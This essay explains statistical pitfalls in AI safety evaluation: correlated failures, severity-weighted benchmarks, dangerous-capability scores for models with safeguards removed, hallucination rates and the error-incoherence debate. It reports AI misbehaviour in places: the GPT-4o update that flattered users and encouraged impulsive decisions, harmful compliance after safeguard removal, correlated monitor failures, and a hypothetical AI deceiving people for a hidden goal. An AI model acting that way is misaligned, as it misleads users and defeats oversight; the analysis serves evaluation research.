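Suppose N people use a system on a given day and each has a chance p of a harmful failure. Let ρ be the correlation between any two users' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. Each user contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of users contributes ρp(1 − p). Adding these up gives

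variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows how far the total typically is from its average. With 1 million users and a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, the average is 100 failures a day in every row below.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
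| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

If each of 1 million users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure on any given day, the average is 100 failures a day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If failures are independent, almost every day has between 70 and 130 failures. If all users fail together, there are no failures on most days, but about once in 27 years all 1 million users have one on the same day. A correlation of just 0.0001 between users' failures would be very hard to detect by comparing individual users, but it makes the standard deviation of the daily count ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

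The harm rate per user is the same whether failures are independent or fully shared, but the chance of at least one failure in a day is almost 100% if they are independent and only 0.01% if they are fully shared. The system with shared failures therefore looks far safer when judged by that daily chance, and a long period without incidents is weak evidence of its safety.

Growth makes the daily number of independent failures more predictable. With 100 million users, the average would be 10,000 failures a day and the standard deviation about 100, or 1% of the average. With fully shared failures, the standard deviation would be 1 million, still 100 times the average. A helpline or hospital can plan for a steady number of cases, but no realistic amount of spare capacity would be enough for a day when the system fails all 100 million users.

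### The GPT-4o update

A real shared failure began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. At the time, GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

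More tests of the same kind would not have prevented this. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small share of users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The rule of three can only give an upper bound on the rate of a failure that the tests measure.

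Not everyone who used the update came to harm, so the correlation between users was well below 1. But so many people were exposed that if the flattery had led 1 in 10,000 weekly users to make a seriously harmful decision, that would have been 50,000 people within a few days.

Central control also made the failure easier to end, because OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone, which nobody can do for an open-weight model. Releasing an update to a few users first can limit the damage from a shared fault, but only if the company recognises the fault at that stage.

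### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them reduces shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

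Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as AI improves, mistakes may become rarer and more widely shared.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers chose independently, the chance that all 20 would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable and rightly rejected, but the example shows that the at-least-one formula can be very inaccurate when decisions are correlated.

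Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

Copies of one model are poor checks on each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. Dividing the number of agents by the term in brackets in the variance formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

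10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents didn't improve accuracy much.

The same problem affects safety systems in which one model checks another. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 1% of them. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000 requests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often. Exam questions and forecasts are very different from safety failures, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. A developer would have to measure it before multiplying the two failure rates.

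### Three providers

Insurers worry about shared failures because their business depends on losses that happen at different times. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a defect in one company's model could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total will almost never exceed $20 million. If all the businesses depend on one model and fail with it, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

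Dividing the businesses equally among three providers whose models fail independently would reduce that loss to about $333 million, but a loss of that size would happen in about 3% of years. The expected loss would still be $10 million. If the three models share some weaknesses, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they might, the insurer could still face the full $1 billion.

Despite the 80% figure, one fault would not necessarily affect a quarter or a third of all AI products, because businesses use different versions of a model for different tasks and many add their own safeguards. But Trout and colleagues consider the risk serious enough to recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures at a model provider. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it set off a slowdown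 and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. For the most extreme risks, they suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurance fund for AI developers and government support.

### Frequency against number of victims

Engineers who assess chemical plants and other hazardous sites show common small accidents and rare large ones on a single curve, usually called an F–N curve. It plots how many events a year have at least a given number of victims. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so accidents with 1 victim and with 1,000 fit on the same chart.

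The table gives points on such a curve for three versions of the system, each with 1 million users and an average of 100 failures a day. Each fault harms a single user in one version, 1,000 users in another, and all users in the third.

| Events a year with at least | Each fault harms 1 user | Each fault harms 1,000 users | Each fault harms every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 victim | 36,500 | 36.5 | 0.0365 |
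| 1,000 victims | 0 | 36.5 | 0.0365 |
| 1 million victims | 0 | 0 | 0.0365 |

All three versions harm an average of 36,500 people a year, so they have the same annual average and harm rate. But the curve shows that only the last could harm a million people at once.

Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allows accidents with at least 10 deaths no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents with at least 100 deaths no more than once in 10 million years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer, so the guideline is stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would justify. Whether this extra strictness is right is a matter of values, since 100 deaths in separate accidents are as great a loss of life as 100 deaths in one. One reason for it is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and other services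 and so cause further harm.

When use grows tenfold, independent faults, which each harm one person, cause ten times as many events of the same size, and the curve moves up. Shared faults, which each harm every user, cause the same number of events with ten times as many victims in each, and the curve moves to the right. Expected harm grows tenfold in both cases. But to compensate for the growth under a limit with the Dutch slope, the developer would have to make the independent faults 10 times rarer and the shared faults 100 times rarer.

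## Does a harmful answer from a frontier model count the same as one from a small model?

Most published safety tests count them the same. Suppose a small model and a frontier model both answer a request for help with a cyberattack. Each answer counts as one success in the attack success rate, even if the small model's instructions are useless and the frontier model's would work. Refusal rates have the same weakness, because they depend only on whether the model declined.

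*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* compares GPT-5 with GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-5 is far more capable, which could also make it more dangerous, because it can produce harmful material, such as a weapon design, that GPT-2 can't.

### What counts as a success

Some answers that count as successful attacks could not hurt anyone. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A grading program that searches for refusal phrases found none, so it recorded a success.

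The researchers ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 answers from two small Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader made Llama-2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), though that gap could be due to chance, and another made Llama-3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). When one of the researchers labelled the answers by hand, the two models were about equal, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

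Test questions can be harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Answering it counts the same as explaining how to set up a phishing website.

### Benchmarks that grade severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks, of which 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Just 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The other 22 rely on the developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

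The review recommends basing severity levels on earlier research, regulation or professional standards. Software engineers already have a common scoring system for security flaws, and trauma doctors have one for injuries. The review also recommends that benchmark developers state how far apart the levels are. Ten answers at level 1 and two answers at level 5 both have a total score of 10, but if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the two level 5 answers do 2,000 times as much harm as the other ten.

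Another proposal is to convert test results into money. The review combines its prevalence-adjusted failure rates with the typical loss per failure to estimate a liability of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is easier to act on than a failure rate. The review also suggests adding a safety margin, as engineers do, to allow for what the test missed.

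### Effective dangerous capability

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine a model's knowledge with its willingness to help. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to hazardous biology. The questions are harmless, and the researchers count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal doesn't lower the score. Compliance is the share of 283 openly harmful requests about biology that the model answers, as judged by another language model.

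They measured five Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards.

| Parameters | Accuracy, safeguards removed | Compliance, safeguards removed | Product, safeguards removed | Product, safeguards intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.00 |
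| 70 billion | 82% | 78% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Without safeguards, the product of compliance and accuracy doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Compliance rises by 38% and accuracy by 49%, so measuring compliance alone would miss more than half of the increase. With safeguards intact, the product shows no steady trend with model size. Since anyone can download these models and remove the safeguards, the higher figures, measured without safeguards, are the better guide to what a determined attacker could get.

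Multiplying compliance by accuracy can reverse a ranking based on compliance alone. Suppose a small model complies with 90% of harmful requests and has an accuracy of 40%, while a frontier model complies with 60% and has an accuracy of 80%. The small model has the higher compliance rate, but the frontier model has the higher product, 0.48 compared with 0.36.

| | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
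| Compliance | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The small model complies 1.5 times as often, but the frontier model's product is a third higher. To match the small model's product, the frontier model would have to cut its compliance rate to 45%.

Dombrowski and colleagues' data contain a similar case. After a different method of removing safeguards, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 86% of requests and the 405-billion-parameter model with 77%, but their products were 0.63 and 0.65. The gap between the products is small enough to be due to chance, so the two models are better described as tied.

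### Problems with multiplying

Each question in the multiple-choice test has four options, so a model that knows nothing should still get about 25% right. If it complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25 instead of zero. The standard correction for guessing is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

In the hypothetical example, this lowers the small model's accuracy to 20% and the frontier model's to 73%. The products become 0.18 and 0.44, so the frontier model's is now 2.4 times the small model's. For the real Llama models without safeguards, the gap between the largest and the smallest grows from a factor of 2.1 to 2.6, so the uncorrected metric makes weak models look more dangerous than they are.

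Multiplying also assumes that compliance and knowledge are independent. If a model knows the answers to 80% of questions and complies with 50%, the product is 40%, but the share of questions on which it does both could be from 30% to 50%. The two tests use different questions, so the actual share can't be calculated from their results.

Picking one of four options is also much easier than writing usable instructions. Removing the 8-billion-parameter model's safeguards left its accuracy at 73% but lowered a quality score for its written answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70. The largest model's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The product doesn't reflect this loss of quality.

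The strangest result comes from Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models. With safeguards intact, the 0.5-billion-parameter model has a product of 0.38 (51% × 74%), while the 72-billion-parameter model has a product of 0.18 (84% × 21%). Correcting for guessing narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

That ranking may be right for someone who needs one simple fact, but it is hard to believe for a long project. Suppose a project requires k correct answers in a row, and the model either helps with all of it or refuses. The metric would then be accuracyᵏ × compliance. The larger Qwen model overtakes the smaller one at k = 3, and at k = 10 its score is about 40 times as high.

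Dombrowski and colleagues call their metric a proxy. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing them could itself be dangerous. Even a direct measurement would not show how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

### Fewer failures or milder ones

A failure rate doesn't measure severity, so it can miss that failures have become milder. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI compared two training methods on otherwise similar models. The new method produced slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests, but OpenAI thought the additional ones were probably less severe.

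The paper also compares GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, with the older model o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% could do moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In a separate test, human reviewers rated 15% of o3's answers and 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's as unsafe or borderline unsafe, a drop of a third. The share rated clearly unsafe fell by half.

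*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone, whether they affect other people and whether they give someone new access. One defence lowered the attack success rate while the most severe outcomes became more common, although there were too few of them to establish a pattern.

A larger study in medicine had mixed results. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, using a framework called SaFE-Scale. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient if a doctor acted on them. The table compares four of the conditions, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

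| What the models received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step AI search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Notes by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

Switching from the single search to the multi-step one made the models more accurate, but high-risk errors rose slightly, by 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two questions per model. Risky errors that a model repeated consistently when asked again rose more clearly, from 5.7% to 8.0%. But answers that directly support an unsafe decision, the most dangerous category, became slightly rarer.

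The clinician's notes cut errors by more than three-quarters but left the share of errors that were high-risk almost unchanged. Severity doesn't always change when frequency does, so evaluators have to measure both.

The study is weaker evidence about model size because its 34 models, which ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, also differed in design and training data. Wind and colleagues did not try to isolate the effect of size or fit a scaling law. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%, so a hospital's choice of reference material could matter more than its choice of model.

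### Average and worst case

An average severity score can also obscure rare, very harmful answers. A model whose answers all score 1 for harm has the same average as one that scores 20 on every twentieth answer and 0 on the rest.

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) report both the average harm score and the average score for the worst 5% of answers. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three AI judges score each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. They converted each score h to −log(1 − h), which spreads out scores near 1, and added up the four results.

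| Model | Average | Average of worst 5% | Share of total from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

According to the paper's abstract, models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but the published results contain no such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same average, and their worst cases differ by only 8%. They are also the only pair, out of 55, in which the model with the lower average has the more severe worst cases.

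The last column, derived from the other two, is more informative. The worst 5% of answers account for about half of the total harm score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model, but only a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B, the most harmful. If this pattern holds more widely, a safer model's remaining harm is concentrated in a few prompts, which a small test can easily miss.

### Robustness and model size

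If larger models failed much less often, that could make up for their more competent harmful answers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tested whether size makes models harder to attack. It used models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. An attack counted as a success only if it made a model fail on an example the model had previously got right, so that weak models were not penalised for lack of ability.

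Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. But among chat models with safety training, each larger model was harder to attack than the last.

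Howe and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models learn more from each example in safety training. When they trained models on examples of attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more computing power. Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested, since attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computing power. The advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually pass to the defenders.

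The models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested with safeguards intact don't show a consistent effect of size either. Among the Qwen models, compliance with harmful biology requests fell from 74% for the smallest to 21% for the largest. The Llama models complied with 0–3% of requests at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the figure was 18%.

### The case for unweighted rates

A developer can choose severity weights that make its model look safer. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts Model C gives 50 mildly harmful answers and 1 severe one, while Model D gives 10 mild and 3 severe. If one severe answer counts as much as w mild ones, C scores 50 + w and D scores 10 + 3w, so D looks safer when w is below 20 and C looks safer when w is above 20.

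| Weight of a severe answer (w) | Model C | Model D | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 51 | 13 | D |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | D |
| 20 | 70 | 70 | tie |
| 100 | 150 | 310 | C |

D's developer could defend a weight of 10 and C's a weight of 100, and each would have the safer model.

The choice of scale has a large effect, even when researchers make it honestly. The worst cases of Llama 3.1 405B are five times as bad as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the stretched scale that Abhishek and colleagues prefer, but only 1.3 times as bad on their alternative scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Wan and colleagues found that raising the cutoff on a five-point harm scale from 3 to 5 lowered the attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, although the answers and their scores stayed the same.

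AI judges can agree on how severe a harm is and still be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, three judges agreed closely on severity, with a score of 0.91 where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three failed to recognise when an agent's actions formed a chain of increasing harm, the most severe level on the scale.

A plain failure rate is easier to audit, because a checker only has to decide whether each answer broke a stated rule. That doesn't make it objective. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader's errors can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

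measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%.

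An auditor can detect this by hand-checking a sample of answers from each system. Severity grades need the same check, and people are likely to disagree about them more often. A developer can avoid choosing weights by publishing the number of failures at each severity level. Readers can then calculate the plain rate for C and D, or see that D looks safer only if a severe answer counts for less than 20 mild ones.

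## When do percentages and multiples mislead between weak and strong models?

A percentage calculated only from a model's failures can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a student makes 20 mistakes in one exam, 10 of them careless, and 5 in the next, 4 of them careless. Careless mistakes have risen from 50% to 80% of all mistakes, though their number has fallen from 10 to 4. Two measures of AI models, the hallucination rate and error-incoherence, are also calculated only from failures. Multiples such as "2.5 times as dangerous" can mislead too, because their meaning depends on a starting level that readers often don't know.

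### The hallucination rate

An AI model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of how often this happens on difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. A model can answer each question or admit that it doesn't know. The test's hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

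The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate is therefore the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance. If a is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, then

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − a) × h

Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses wrongly on 50% of the rest. A strong model knows 70% and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest.

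| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 70% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 59% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 30% | 17.7% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 43% | 20% |

The strong model has the higher hallucination rate but gives far fewer wrong answers. Even if it guessed wrongly every time it didn't know, it would be wrong on 30% of all questions, the same as the weak model. The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received.

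The two models' rates also come from different questions. Suppose the test has 40 easy questions, 30 hard ones and 30 very hard ones. The weak model knows only the easy answers, and the strong model also knows the hard ones. The weak model guesses on 41% of the hard questions, and both models guess on 59% of the very hard ones. The weak model therefore guesses on 50% of the questions it can't answer, while the strong model guesses on 59%, because it has only very hard questions left. The strong model's rate is higher even though both models guess equally often on the questions neither can answer.

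### The leading models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, it is possible to work out the third. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions. Since it failed to answer 32% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 69%. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures are a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which give

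accuracy = (0.54 + 0.11) / (1 + 0.11) ≈ 59%

The third model in the table is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 59% and ranks its accuracy second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If that ranking included the older Fable 5.1, Astra's accuracy was at least about 68%.

| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
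|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68% or more | 59% | 19% or less | 22% or less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

The published figures are whole numbers, so the derived ones could be off by a few points. The hallucination rate ranks the models correctly here but exaggerates the gap. Astra's rate is more than five times Carbon's, while its share of wrong answers is at most about four times Carbon's.

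Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. The net score gives equal weight to both, and Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 on it. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, Carbon's score is 58.6 − 4.6c and Fable's is 68 − 22c. Fable is ahead when c is below about 0.54, which might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later. A doctor looking up a dose would set c far higher and should prefer Carbon.

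The rate is most misleading for very weak models. In September 2026, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

Journalists and companies can also misdescribe the hallucination rate. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as the share of all answers that are wrong. The article reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. These can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The model was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

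A fall in the rate can even understate an improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it hallucinated "half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, a cut of 45%. But this rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Astra had fewer of those because its accuracy was 4 points higher. If Sol's accuracy was 60%, wrong answers fell by half, from 37% of all questions to 18%.

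### Why the rate is still useful

The number of easy questions in a test affects the share of questions a model gets wrong, but not its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines to answer 200. It is wrong on 20% of the questions, and its hallucination rate is 50% because it gave wrong answers to 200 of the 400 questions it didn't get right. If the testers remove 300 questions that it got right, it is wrong on 29% of the rest, but its hallucination rate is still 50%.

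Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting others. Most models' net scores fell, although the models hadn't changed. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the old test, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% on the new one. The new questions could have affected this rate too, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

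The rate therefore describes what a model tends to do when it doesn't know something. This is useful to a developer training models to admit ignorance, but a user needs the share of wrong answers, preferably on questions like their own. All three models would make fewer mistakes on everyday questions, which are mostly much easier than the test questions.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether AI models fail in consistent ways. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal could do harm deliberately and competently, a central worry in AI safety. A model that behaves differently each time is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme.

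They gave each model the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all questions:

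error-incoherence = total variance / total error

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, all of its error comes from inconsistency.

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses the probabilities that the model gives the options. Let y be the correct answer, f the probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ an average of f over many attempts. Bias² is D(y‖f̄) and variance is the average of D(f̄‖f), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers report that two other versions, including one based on squared differences, gave similar results.

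The version with squared differences is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one in a share p of its attempts. Then

bias² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error = 2(1 − p)

Dividing variance by error gives an error-incoherence of p. If training raises the model's success on this question from 20% to 80%, its error falls from 1.6 to 0.4, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The variance is 0.32 both times, so the model has not become more erratic. Error-incoherence rises only because bias² falls from 1.28 to 0.08.

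Over many questions, the figure is less closely related to accuracy. Questions that the model always gets right add nothing to bias or variance, so a stronger model's figure, like its hallucination rate, comes from the smaller and harder set of questions that it still gets wrong.

Both parts of the error can fall while the ratio rises.

| | Weak model | Strong model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 | −90% |
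| Variance | 0.10 | 0.03 | −70% |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.04 | −80% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.50 | 0.75 | +50% |

The strong model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Its error-incoherence is higher because its bias² fell by a larger factor than its variance.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a Chinese family of open-weight models. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs that an agent has to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected.

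The clearest result is that, on every kind of task, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts into a half with more reasoning than usual and a half with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the half with more reasoning.

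That comparison removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may have one wrong answer that looks right at a glance and several others that seem plausible only after a long argument. The question itself would then lead short attempts to the same mistake and long ones to different mistakes.

The results on model size were mixed.

| Setting | As models get larger or more capable |
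|---|---|
| Qwen3 on easy MMLU questions | Error-incoherence falls |
| Qwen3 on the hardest MMLU questions | Error-incoherence stays level or rises, with a lot of noise |
| Small models trained on an artificial task | Error-incoherence rises |
| Survey of people's opinions | People rate more intelligent entities as less coherent |

The Qwen3 models had up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty, which they measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. But on those questions variance fell more slowly than bias, as in the example above. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned at the same length, so length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

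In the artificial task, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as models learning the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

Inconsistent errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging three answers would cut the strong model's variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and halve its total error. Averaging doesn't help an agent that has already deleted a file, because it can't retry the action.

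If a model's error on a question is mostly bias, everyone who asks that question tends to get the same wrong answer. If the error is mostly variance, some users get the right answer and the failures are closer to independent.

### The dispute over the paper

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is nearly 1, but it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM asks why anyone should conclude that such a model won't pursue goals that conflict with ours. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0.

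RobertM also objects to the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour. A model can be highly incoherent by the paper's definition and still carry out long plans successfully, because the definition covers only its errors. RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

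Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior researcher, replied that the measure describes the kind of failure, not its amount. In his view, everyone expects total error to fall as models improve, and the question is what the remaining failures will look like. An AI that deceived people in pursuit of a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. He would also prefer the model in RobertM's example to one whose errors were mostly bias, since any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to last from one attempt to the next.

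One of the researchers agreed in the comments under RobertM's post that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and say the effect of longer reasoning is their most robust finding. RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that effect.

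RobertM is right that error-incoherence can't show how dangerous a model is. A model with a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30 has the same error-incoherence, 0.75, as one with 0.01 and 0.03, but ten times as much consistent error. The ratio can also rise when bias hasn't fallen. If variance grows from 0.01 to 0.09 while bias² stays at 0.01, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the model is just as likely to pursue a wrong goal as before. Anyone who wants reassurance about consistent misbehaviour needs to see that bias itself is low.

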